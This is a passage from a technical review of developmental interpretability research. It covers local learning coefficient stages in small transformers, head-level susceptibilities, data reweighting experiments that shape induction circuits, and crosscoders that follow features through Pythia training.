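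The two future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed or the model's outputs showed any sign of induction. They composed with several of these heads at first. During LM3 and LM4, they kept their connections to the two previous-token heads and lost much of their connection to the others.

This finding supports the idea that behavioural tests can miss important development. It also shows that "the n-gram stage" is an incomplete name for LM2, since a different mechanism was beginning to form at the same time. What appears in one stage of the LLC curve may have started in an earlier one.

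Hoogland and colleagues found no particular change in LM5, which takes up two-thirds of the training run. The curve may contain further boundaries in this period, but the estimates late in training were too noisy for them to draw conclusions. They also could not explain why the LLC fell in LM3. The accompanying post calls the fall mysterious, though they speculated that the heads might be interacting in some way that makes the loss more degenerate.

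They also trained a one-layer model, which cannot form the same induction circuit but should still learn bigrams and n-grams. At step 900, exactly as in the two-layer model, it reached its lowest bigram score, began to depend on the positional embedding and started to improve on the same n-grams. This is good evidence that something real happens at that step. The LLC curve matched less well, with an extra boundary at about step 400 and then a fall until step 900. The team did not closely investigate the cause. Either some unidentified change had finished at step 400, or the LLC can pause without any change that matters to the model's behaviour.

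### The regression model

The second model is smaller, with 51,717 weights, but it does have MLPs. In each sequence it saw up to eight examples of a linear rule. The researchers drew a hidden vector t of four random numbers, then random inputs x, and calculated each output as y = t · x plus a little noise. The model had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Because every sequence had a new t, the model could not store the rule in its weights and had to work it out from the context.

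This setting makes it easier to say what the model should do. With no examples, the best guess is zero, because t averages to zero over all sequences. As examples accumulate, a good learner can estimate t, so its error falls. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model for 500,000 steps and again found five stages.

| Stage | Last step | Loss | Estimated LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
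| LR1 | 1,000 | falls | rises | Best guess without context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | falls | rises | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | falls | falls | Specialisation to typical inputs; normalisation weights collapse near the output |
| LR4 | 320,000 | falls | falls | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | falls | rises | None known |

LR1 corresponds to the bigram stage. The model learned to predict values close to zero whatever the context, and its average squared prediction fell to 0.1, below the variance of the noise (0.125). In LR2 it learned to use the examples, and its loss on the last example fell well below its loss on the first. Several attention heads settled into distinct patterns during this stage, and towards the end the input embeddings began to occupy fewer dimensions.

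In LR3 and LR4 the LLC fell while the model kept improving at its training task, but its performance got worse on inputs much larger than those it usually saw. The test loss alone would not have revealed this decline, because it improved steadily. Hoogland and colleagues describe the change as overfitting to the input distribution. The model lost some of its ability to handle unusual inputs in exchange for slightly better answers to typical ones. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data, because every batch contained new sequences.

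The internal change in these stages involved layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In LR3 many of these weights went rapidly to zero in the normalisation just before the output, as did many weights in the matrix that produces the output. The model's prediction came to depend on only a few dimensions of the residual stream. In LR4 the collapse spread to earlier normalisations, especially the one before the first attention layer, though it affected a smaller share of the weights there.

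A simplified calculation shows why such a collapse could lower the LLC. Suppose a normalisation weight a multiplies one coordinate, which then feeds into k further weights b₁ to b_k. The output depends on these weights only through the k products ab₁ to ab_k. If each product has a specific non-zero best value, there are k constrained directions, which contribute k/2 to the LLC. If the best value of every product is zero, the loss near the solution behaves like a²(b₁² + … + b_k²). Setting a to zero then makes all k products zero, and the contribution is only 1/2. With k = 10, the contribution drops from 5 to 1/2.

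Hoogland and colleagues offer this kind of explanation with two reservations. First, it strictly requires the weights to be exactly zero at the solution, but in practice a researcher has to decide how small is small enough. Second, they do not know whether the collapse accounts for the whole fall in the LLC. Still, the explanation is more concrete than any they have for LM3, because it connects the falling estimate to weights that anyone can inspect.

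The regression model has five stages at the chosen tolerance, but a looser tolerance adds boundaries at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, making nine. Some of the extra boundaries coincide with recognisable changes. For example, in-context learning had already emerged by step 7,500, although stage LR2 continues to step 40,000.

### Other runs and other measures

A single training run could pause by chance, so Hoogland and colleagues repeated the experiments with other random seeds, five in the regression setting. The runs divided into similar stages. The regression stage boundaries fell at slightly different steps from run to run, but the stages came in the same order.

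For the regression model they also compared the LLC with two statistics of the Hessian, its trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions) and its largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest direction). The two statistics showed only two of the four boundaries. They rose with the LLC early in LR2 but began to fall at around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. In LR3 they fell along with the LLC until about step 120,000, when they began to rise while the LLC continued to fall.

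The two curves move in opposite directions for tens of thousands of steps, which would not happen if the estimator simply tracked the steepest directions. But a rising estimate could still reflect steepening in moderately curved directions, about which the trace and the largest eigenvalue provide little information. The comparison therefore does not show how much of each rise or fall reflects degeneracy.

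The 2024 version of the study also looked for stages with a second method that did not use the LLC. The team recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of texts at each checkpoint and reduced them to a three-dimensional path with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They looked for turning points that appeared at the same time in every two-dimensional view of the path. The language model had two, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The first concerned whether the next token should begin a new word, which is not the change the other scores had picked out around that time. The second involved repeated sequences of the kind that induction heads predict.

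The agreement was looser in the regression model, where the turning points came at about steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,000 and 169,000, while the LLC boundaries were at 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. The team pointed out that random walks also produce smooth, looping paths under this kind of analysis, so a turning point alone is weak evidence. The published version of the study omits the method.

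### What the study leaves unexplained

Hoogland and colleagues found a correlation in time between the LLC and the development of two small models, but they did not intervene on the degeneracy of the loss to see whether development changed. They titled the 2024 version *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* and a later draft *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. For publication, they changed "Drives" to "and", which fits the experiments better, and described the evidence as suggestive.

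The evidence is also largely retrospective, as Barez and colleagues note, and nobody has yet used the method to predict a transition. The procedure found the stage boundaries in the language model automatically, but the team chose the scores used to interpret the stages, and they already knew from earlier work that such models learn bigrams and form induction heads. They found nothing in LM5, where earlier work offered less guidance. The collapse of the normalisation weights comes closer to a discovery, since they had to coin a name for it.

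No theory explains the stages in which the LLC falls. In seven of the ten stages, the loss fell and the LLC rose, which matches the singular learning process. In the other three both fell, which the short free energy formula cannot explain as a Bayesian transition. Hoogland and colleagues note that smaller terms in the formula may affect the competition, and they loosely interpret a falling LLC as compression, in which a model finds a simpler way to do what it already does. That interpretation fits the regression model, but it does not obviously fit stage LM3, in which the model was beginning to build a new circuit.

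Independent theoretical work suggests one reason training might pause. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies transformers that must infer from a sequence how its last few tokens determine the next one. It proves that simpler solutions, which use fewer preceding tokens than the full rule requires, are near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is almost zero. A model that reaches one can therefore stay close to it for a long time. This would explain a pause between learning bigrams and learning longer n-grams.

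The result does not apply directly to the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, whose gradients never came close to vanishing. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that at a boundary the model may be at a stationary point for some of the data, such as text that bigrams predict well, while it continues to learn from the rest. This would reconcile the two findings, because the LLC curve would respond to that part of the data even though the total loss kept falling. The hypothesis is plausible, but the study does not test it by dividing up the data.

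Another weakness of estimating the LLC for the whole model on all its data is that the estimate detects only large changes, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge. One circuit may be forming while another simplifies, and their effects on the LLC can partly cancel. A small circuit could also form in the middle of a stage without producing a plateau.

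## The same case at the level of single attention heads

A change in the LLC of a whole model doesn't show which part of the model changed or what kind of text it was learning to predict. Timaeus and its collaborators therefore began to estimate many numbers for each checkpoint, including one for each attention head. Most of this work uses the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, so researchers can compare the results directly with the five stages found in that model.

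### An LLC for one head or one kind of text

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, defined two refinements of the LLC. The weight-refined LLC of a head is the LLC calculated when only that head's weights can vary. The data-refined LLC lets all the weights vary but replaces the loss on the training data with the loss on other data, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two to estimate one head's LLC on code, by letting SGLD move only that head's weights and computing both the gradients and the recorded losses on code.

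A head's refined LLC describes how tightly the data constrain that head when the rest of the network is held at its current values. The refined LLCs of a model's parts therefore need not add up to the LLC of the whole model. The loss (x + y)² has an LLC of 1/2. If either variable is fixed, the other must take one exact value to minimize the loss, so both refined LLCs are also 1/2 and their sum is 1. The loss x²y² also has an LLC of 1/2 at zero, but if either variable is fixed at zero, the other can take any value without changing the loss, so both refined LLCs are 0.

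The refined estimates have the same weaknesses as the original. In particular, training on mixed text gives no reason to expect the weights to be at a minimum of the loss on code. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the estimated values are accurate, but they have some confidence that the estimates rank the heads correctly.

They sorted the heads by role, using attention patterns and ablations. In the labels below, the layer comes before the colon and the head after it, both counted from zero.

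| Role | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | 0:1, 0:4 | none |
| Attends to the current token | 0:5 | none |
| Induction | none | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | 1:0 to 1:5 |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, that may have other tokens in between. The multigram heads are all the heads left over after the others were named, though ablating them mainly damages the prediction of multigrams.

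Early in training, the weight-refined LLC curves of the heads look alike. Later they separate, and heads with the same role have curves of similar height and shape. Given only the curves, a standard clustering algorithm sorted the heads into groups that matched the roles. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams had higher values, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, had lower ones. This is a small test, with 16 heads, 11 of them in a leftover category, but the roles were measured separately from the curves.

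At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same weight-refined LLC, but the data-refined LLC on code was clearly higher for head 1:6. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialised in repeated patterns that are common in code. To test this, they ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions suffered most. These tokens involved punctuation and special characters more often for 1:6 than for the other head.

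### The multigram circuit

The same study found a circuit that nobody had described before. A one-layer model can predict simple multigrams, but harder ones may require coordination between heads in different layers. Heads that begin to coordinate may have to stop predicting some of the simple multigrams they had learned. To look for this, the team trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data for a data-refined LLC, which measured how much each head in the two-layer model was involved in patterns simple enough for one layer.

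During stage LM3, these estimates began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer while they rose for heads in the second. The fall was unexpected because ablations suggested that the first-layer heads were mainly predicting multigrams throughout training. The team suspected that these heads were switching to a supporting role, passing information to multigram heads in the second layer, and three checks supported this.

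- At the end of training, ablating 0:7 damaged the prediction of closing brackets, the same patterns that suffered when the team ablated 1:5 in the second layer. At step 8,500, 0:7 had been responsible for a different set of multigrams.
- The team ablated the first-layer multigram heads only as far as their output fed into 1:5, a technique called path patching. On nested brackets, this began to raise the loss around the time they had predicted. On brackets without nesting, it had little effect by the end of training.
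- K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and rose again from LM4, at the same time for all the first-layer multigram heads.

The researchers used the refined LLC to decide where to look, and ablations and path patching provided most of the evidence that the circuit exists. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and it partly answers the complaint that the method only finds what researchers already know. The example also shows that further training can make old findings outdated. Prediction of some simple multigrams moved from the first layer to the second between step 8,500 and the end of training, so a different mechanism was then predicting them. A label given to head 0:7 at step 8,500 would have been wrong by step 50,000.

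### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC still averages over a whole body of text. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of single tokens using the susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to an outside field. Here the field corresponds to a small change in the training data that gives more weight to one token y in its context x. The response is the change in how much the loss rises, on average, when one head's weights vary.

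Nobody has to retrain the model to measure this. Giving a token more weight makes the localised posterior favour weight settings where the loss on that token is low. If these settings also tend to have a low overall loss, the average overall loss falls. The size of the response therefore depends on how the two losses vary together among the samples that SGLD has already drawn. For a head C, the susceptibility is

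χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the rise in overall loss when only the weights of C move, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the overall loss.

An induction head can help predict "leys" at the second mention of the Dursleys. In a simplified example with invented numbers, three samples of the head's weights raise the overall loss by 0, 0.02 and 0.04 nats, and the loss on "leys" in those samples is 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Changes that damage the head also worsen this prediction, so the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is about −0.006. At the first "Mrs Potter", the head wrongly favours "Dursley" over "Potter". If the loss on "Potter" in the same samples is 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, damaging the head improves the prediction, and the susceptibility is about +0.007. Baker and colleagues call a negative value expression, because the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suppression,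 because the head hinders predicting it. They apply these terms after subtracting each head's average over all tokens.

They measured susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and arranged them in one table per layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The first component accounted for 95.3 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99.1 per cent in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads, positive for the ends of words and negative for their beginnings, so it mostly reflected how the whole model divides text into words.

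The second component picked out the induction circuit. In the first layer, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head had positive loadings, and the other five heads had negative ones. In the second layer, the two induction heads had positive loadings and the other six had negative ones. The component also separated tokens in repeated phrases from tokens at the ends of words. The induction circuit appeared in the same way in all four models the team trained from different random seeds. Eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so a match in both layers and all four seeds is very unlikely to be chance.

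This is better evidence than timing alone, because the analysis identified the right heads without measuring their attention. But the second component accounts for only 1.8 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, and the team could recognise it because they already knew the circuit. The third component was related to bracket matching but corresponded less closely to the known heads.

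The signs of susceptibilities are also harder to interpret than the Dursley example suggests. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, note that every head's raw susceptibility to repeated phrases is positive, including those of the induction heads. Read literally, this would mean that induction heads suppress the patterns they predict. A difference between heads identifies the circuit, and it shows most clearly after the researchers put every head on the same scale.

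Baker and colleagues found hardly any correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in that token's loss when the head is ablated. They took this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means a large susceptibility can't replace an ablation as a test of whether a prediction depends on a head.

### How the pattern of susceptibilities develops

Each token in its context has one susceptibility for each of the 16 heads, so it can be treated as a point in a 16-dimensional space. Tokens whose predictions involve the heads in similar ways should lie close together. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) plots these points at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 using UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The paper compares each point to a cell in an embryo, and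 the token's 16 susceptibilities to the activity of the cell's genes.

The finished plot is long and thin, and the team calls it a "rainbow serpent" because different kinds of token form coloured bands along it. The shape reflects how much the heads have in common. The first principal component, which is roughly the average susceptibility of all the heads, accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variance at step 900 and 95.2 per cent at the end of training. The remaining share, which reflects differences between heads, grew about fourfold, from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the heads became more specialised, but most of what susceptibilities measure in this model is still shared across heads. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, likewise found that a trend shared across the model explained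 much of the agreement between geometry and a known circuit.

Repeated phrases that induction heads predict were scattered through the plot at step 9,000 and formed a separate band by step 17,500. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. The average susceptibilities for repeated phrases rose slowly from around step 2,000, then quickly from shortly before step 10,000. The quick rise fits the stages in which the circuit forms, and the slow one fits the K-composition scores, which were already rising during LM2.

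The plots also showed a pattern the team had not been looking for. By step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, had separated from the rest. They were spaces that followed other spaces. The group later rejoined the main body as a "spacing fin", in which tokens lie further out when more spaces precede them, sometimes hundreds. Other seeds produced similar plots. The researchers propose that the model has developed a structure for counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads. The ordering supports this but does not prove it, and they have not worked out how the structure operates. They also suspect that their tokenizer made the fin more prominent, because it often treats a space as a separate token.

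*Embryology of a Language Model* warns that UMAP, which produces these two-dimensional plots, does not preserve large-scale structure and spreads points out evenly even where the real density varies, so the distance between two faraway bands, or the thickness of one, may mean little. The team concentrated on large features that depend on which points are neighbours, and checked some of them in other ways. For example, the group of spaces stayed separate at step 9,000 when they raised the number of neighbours UMAP considers from 45 to 125. The variance figures are safer evidence because they come from the 16-dimensional data rather than the plot.

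### Clusters in Pythia

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, avoided the problem by using UMAP only for illustration. They measured susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, for 780,000 tokens drawn equally from 13 parts of the Pile. They removed the component common to all heads, linked each token to its nearest neighbours in the space of susceptibilities, and searched for clusters of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the cluster. They found 510 clusters.

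Many clusters group tokens by what they do rather than by which token they are. An asterisk used for multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks italics, and an opening bracket in f(x) is separate from one in a list of options such as (a). Different tokens can also share a cluster, as "will", "must", "should" and "would" do when they follow the subject of a sentence. The team wrote the cluster labels with the help of a language model and checked them by hand. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fit more than 90 per cent of their tokens.

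Their explanation is that the training data contain many regular patterns, and that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to them. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons would then lie close together, but only if the model has learned to respond to the pattern they share.

The team also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia-70M, a larger model. A cluster counted as matched if some feature fired unusually strongly on its tokens and only weakly on other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match. Gordon and colleagues caution against overinterpreting this figure, because their method puts each token in exactly one cluster, whereas several features usually fire on the same token, and because the features came from a different model. An unmatched cluster might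 be an error, or a real pattern that the autoencoder represents as a combination of features.

The clusters also stayed coherent when the team recalculated the susceptibilities in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But when the team searched the larger models from scratch, it found only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling becomes harder as models grow. These measurements support the claim that susceptibilities reflect something real about how a model treats its data. But they all come from fully trained models, so they do not show when any of it formed.

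### Changing the data to change the circuit

All the results so far are correlations, between curves and roles or between components and circuits. If a susceptibility really measures how a head responds to a change in the data, researchers should be able to change the data and get the response they predicted. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. For small changes, the theory gives

dμ = χ · dh,

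where dh lists the changes in the weight of each token, dμ lists the resulting changes in the heads, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. Working backwards from a desired dμ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce it. To strengthen or weaken the induction circuit, which corresponds to the second principal component, the answer is to reweight tokens according to their scores on that component.

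They retrained the two-layer model with four weightings of the loss, using four random seeds for each. Tokens with strongly negative scores, mostly in repeated phrases, got 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight. Tokens with positive scores kept their normal weight, and those in between got intermediate weights.

At a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner than in the ordinary models and had higher prefix-matching scores. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. In the runs whose susceptibilities Wang and Murfet analysed, the second component accounted for 3.0 per cent of the variance at normal weight and 1.0 per cent at a weight of 0.

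This shows that the tokens the second component picks out help to cause the induction circuit, which correlation alone could not establish. The result may be unsurprising, since induction does little to lower the loss when repeated phrases don't count towards it. Wang and Murfet did not compare their weighting with a simple rule that finds repeated phrases, so the experiment does not show that susceptibilities choose the data better than such a rule would. Removing the repeated phrases also altered the susceptibilities for numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, and every reweighted model did worse than the ordinary one on the original data. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

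They also tested the spacing fin, using changes they chose by hand. When they replaced runs of spaces in the training data with single spaces, the fin lost its orderly arrangement. When they turned half of all closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, a similar fin grew for brackets. The fin therefore depends on a pattern in the data, but these tests do not show how the model handles it.

In a second experiment, which involved the LLC more directly, Wang and Murfet studied transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data contain no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model can therefore reach perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Its answers on the excluded strings show which rule it learned. Since the two solutions have equal loss, the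 free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the one with the lower LLC.

For models of each kind, the researchers measured how much each training string would raise or lower the LLC. For models that check nesting, strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end stood out as raising it. The researchers replaced more than a third of the incorrect strings in the training data with strings like these. On the new data, the estimated LLC rose for existing models that check nesting and barely changed for models that count. They then trained 100 new models on this data, and all of them learned to count. Their average accuracy on the excluded strings was 0.4 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for models trained on the original data.

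The opposite intervention also changed behaviour in the intended direction. More of the new models learned nesting, and average accuracy rose to 50 per cent. Strings whose two counts differed by two were supposed to cause this by raising the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC fell for every model, and most for those that check nesting, so the behaviour did not change for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for the theory, which covers only small changes. This is plausible, since they had replaced about two-thirds of the incorrect strings.

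In both cases, training favoured the solution whose LLC had fallen relative to the other, as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in time, but changing the training data also changes the gradients and much else, so the experiment does not isolate the LLC as the cause. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) has since extended the method from small models to a reward model with nine billion weights.

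### Influence that changes during training

Wang and Murfet kept their weightings fixed throughout each run, but if development has stages, the same example might matter a great deal at one time and very little at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied how one training example affects the model's loss on another. They measured the covariance between the losses on the two examples among weights sampled near a checkpoint, a quantity closely related to the susceptibility. A positive covariance means that giving more weight to one example should lower the loss on the other.

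Their theory starts from a Bayesian learner in transition between two solutions. Suppose it gives probability p to the new solution and 1 − p to the old one. The covariance between the two examples then includes the term

p(1 − p) × (change in the first loss) × (change in the second loss),

where each change is the difference between the average losses under the two solutions. The term is largest when p is 1/2, halfway through the transition. It is positive if the new solution is better, or worse, for both examples, and negative if it helps one and harms the other. Influence should therefore peak during transitions, and it can change sign.

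Both effects appeared in a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. At first, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow", since both are animals. Once the network began learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example made its predictions for "sparrow" worse. Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern by retraining the network without "dog" and comparing the losses over time. They also tried removing examples only briefly, which did the most damage when the example's estimated influence was greatest.

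In Pythia models, the influence of repeated phrases on one another began to change at around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Opening and closing brackets had a positive influence on each other very early in training, but it soon turned negative as the models learned to tell them apart. An attribution score calculated only from the finished model would not show such reversals, and in a total over the whole run the positive and negative influences could cancel out.

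Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their theory also lacks a firm link between Bayesian transitions and ordinary training. Their most direct evidence that timing matters is therefore an experiment on a small language model. Giving repeated phrases extra weight just as the induction circuit began to form sped up the formation of induction heads much more than doing so earlier. They chose that moment by tracking the circuit, so whether they could have found it from a plateau in the LLC curve remains untested.

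## The case for following individual features through training

Lee and colleagues timed their last experiment by watching the induction circuit form. Researchers who track features think development should generally be studied this way, by following the model's internal structures directly.

An LLC curve gives one number per checkpoint, or one per head, and researchers then have to find out what changed. A feature can be interpreted from the texts on which it fires, so a researcher who sees it appear can also see what the model has begun to represent. Tracking features separately shows when each one changes, even if the changes cancel out in a total. The LLC also stays the same when the residual stream rotates, although every feature then has a new direction. A method that records directions can detect this re-encoding.

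### How a crosscoder follows a feature

It is hard to recognise the same feature at two checkpoints. Separately trained sparse autoencoders number their features differently, and *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also learn partly different features when only the random seed changes. Matching the features afterwards is therefore prone to error. A crosscoder instead fits all the checkpoints together. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the crosscoder to follow features through training. The adapted method has four steps.

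1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations at one layer.
2. For each token, multiply each checkpoint's activations by that checkpoint's encoder matrix, add the results together, and set small values to zero. This gives a single list of feature activations f, which all the checkpoints share.
3. Reconstruct each checkpoint's activations as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, using a separate set of directions d, called decoders, for each checkpoint.
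4. Adjust the encoders and decoders to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a sparsity penalty, both summed over checkpoints. In the simplest version, the penalty is each f multiplied by the length, or norm, of its decoder.

The penalty increases with the norm of a feature's decoder, so the decoder shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature does not help the reconstruction. The feature is therefore forming when the norm rises and fading when it falls. The angle between the feature's decoders at two checkpoints shows whether the model has changed the direction it uses to represent the feature.

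Suppose activations have only two dimensions and a crosscoder with three features covers an early and a late checkpoint. The numbers are invented.

| Feature fires on | Early decoder | Late decoder | Norms | Angle | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, −1.2) | 1, then 2 | 90° | Stronger and re-encoded |
| Nouns formed from verbs | (0, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0, then 1.5 | undefined | Born |
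| The letters "ans" | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 1, then 0.1 | 0° | Decayed |

On the word "reactions", the first feature fires with strength 2, the second with strength 1, and the third not at all. The early reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the late one is 2 × (1.6, −1.2) + (0, 1.5) = (3.2, −0.9). If the real activations are (1.2, 1.5) and (3.3, −1.0), the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.02. The penalty is 2 at the early checkpoint and 5.5 at the late one, so with λ = 0.1 the total loss is 0.03 + 0.75 = 0.78. Training keeps the second feature's early decoder at zero because changing it to (0, 0.5) would raise the early error from 0.01 to 0.36 and add 0.05 to the weighted penalty.

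On "teachers", only the plural feature fires, again with strength 2. A probe that uses the feature's early direction gives 2 at the early checkpoint and 0 at the late one, although the late model represents plural nouns twice as strongly.

A crosscoder uses the same feature activations for every checkpoint, so each feature has a single firing pattern for the whole of training and cannot become broader. When a model broadens a concept, the crosscoder may instead show a narrow feature fading while a wider one grows.

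### When features form

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 published checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

Most features fell into two groups. Initialisation features were already present in the random network. Their norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly decayed. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000, 0.7 per cent of the way through training, and peaked at many different later steps. Most emergent features lasted, with norms above a threshold at more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that began to form at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66 per cent) come from that step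 or later.

Some features appeared abruptly and others gradually. Their shared starting point looks like a stage boundary, but their later peaks are too spread out to suggest further stages common to all features.

In the larger model, the team used simple rules to pick out a few familiar types of feature. Previous-token features, which respond to the token before the current one, appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which had to fire when a pair of tokens was repeated but not when it first appeared, came mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. So did features that fire throughout one particular kind of text. The appearance of previous-token features before induction features fits the induction circuit, in which an induction head normally relies on a previous-token head.

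The team also had Claude Sonnet 4 score 100 random emergent features for complexity, from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a theme found in varied contexts). Complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the scores.

To check that the norm measures a feature's presence, they trained probes to predict whether a shared feature would fire, using only one checkpoint's activations. The probes' errors had a mean correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norms, so features with lower norms tended to be harder to predict from the activations. The two groups also appeared in Pythia models trained from two other seeds, in a GPT-2 model, on a different set of texts, and with half as many checkpoints.

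The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few new features are forming. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. In the first, the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions quickly come close to these frequencies, and its loss approaches the lowest value possible from these frequencies alone. In the second phase, sparse features form and lower the loss further.

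Their other evidence for two phases is the amount of room that features take up. They give each feature i the score

Dᵢ = |dᵢ|² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · dⱼ)²,

where uᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum covers all features, including i itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others scores 1, while two equally strong features that share a direction score 1/2 each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point. In the smaller model it reached about 70 per cent of the number of dimensions available. The team interprets the dip as the compression of initialisation features to make room for new ones.

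The evidence for the order of the two phases is good, and the small language model studied by Hoogland and colleagues also learned bigrams first. The claim that almost no features form in the first phase is less secure, because a sparse dictionary is poorly suited to finding knowledge that a model spreads across many dimensions.

### How far the directions turn

Ge and colleagues also compared each emergent feature's decoder direction across checkpoints. Directions from before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to those from after it. After that, they turned more slowly, and at the end of training they still clearly resembled those just after step 1,000.

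The sharp turn is weaker evidence of re-encoding than the slower turning, which affects features that have already formed. Emergent features have very small norms before step 1,000, and this crosscoder leaves even an inactive feature with a small decoder, so the early direction may belong to a concept that the model does not yet have. The slower turning is also unlikely to come from the crosscoder's starting values, since the team started every checkpoint with identical decoders.

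Stecher and colleagues, who did not use a shared dictionary, found that features' early and late directions were nearly unrelated. They matched features between successive checkpoints when the firing patterns had a correlation of at least 0.5. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, they put the step-1,000 directions of 49 long-lived features into the final representation. This raised the loss by 0.61 nats, more than the 0.52 nats from removing the features. Their next checkpoint after step 1,000 was step 10,000, so they could not tell how much of the change in direction happened soon after step 1,000.

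The firing patterns at step 1,000 also helped predict which features would last. Given one feature that would last and one that would not, a simple classifier ranked the long-lived one higher about four times in five. How broadly a feature fired was among the strongest predictors. Broad features may also be easier to match from one checkpoint to the next, so some of their apparent longevity may come from the matching method.

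### Which features a task depends on

Ge and colleagues used attribution to connect features with behaviour. Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much a measure of performance would change without a given feature. One task was to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first. A feature that marks phrases such as "near the desk" formed later, followed by two that mark where such a phrase ends. The largest contributor shifted among these three later features during training.

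Ablating a few tens of the top features ruined performance on each task, while ablating the same number of random features hurt it far less. On most tasks, the top features alone preserved performance. The exception was completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", perhaps because the features that distinguish the two names are only part of what the task requires.

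In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Deniz Bayazit, Aaron Mueller and Antoine Bosselut examined subject-verb agreement more closely. They chose checkpoints around changes in accuracy or in the similarity of activations, and trained crosscoders on three at a time. For a Pythia model with a billion weights, the three checkpoints came after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The checkpoints for OLMo, another open model, came after 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, and those for the multilingual model BLOOM came after 6, 55 and 341 billion.

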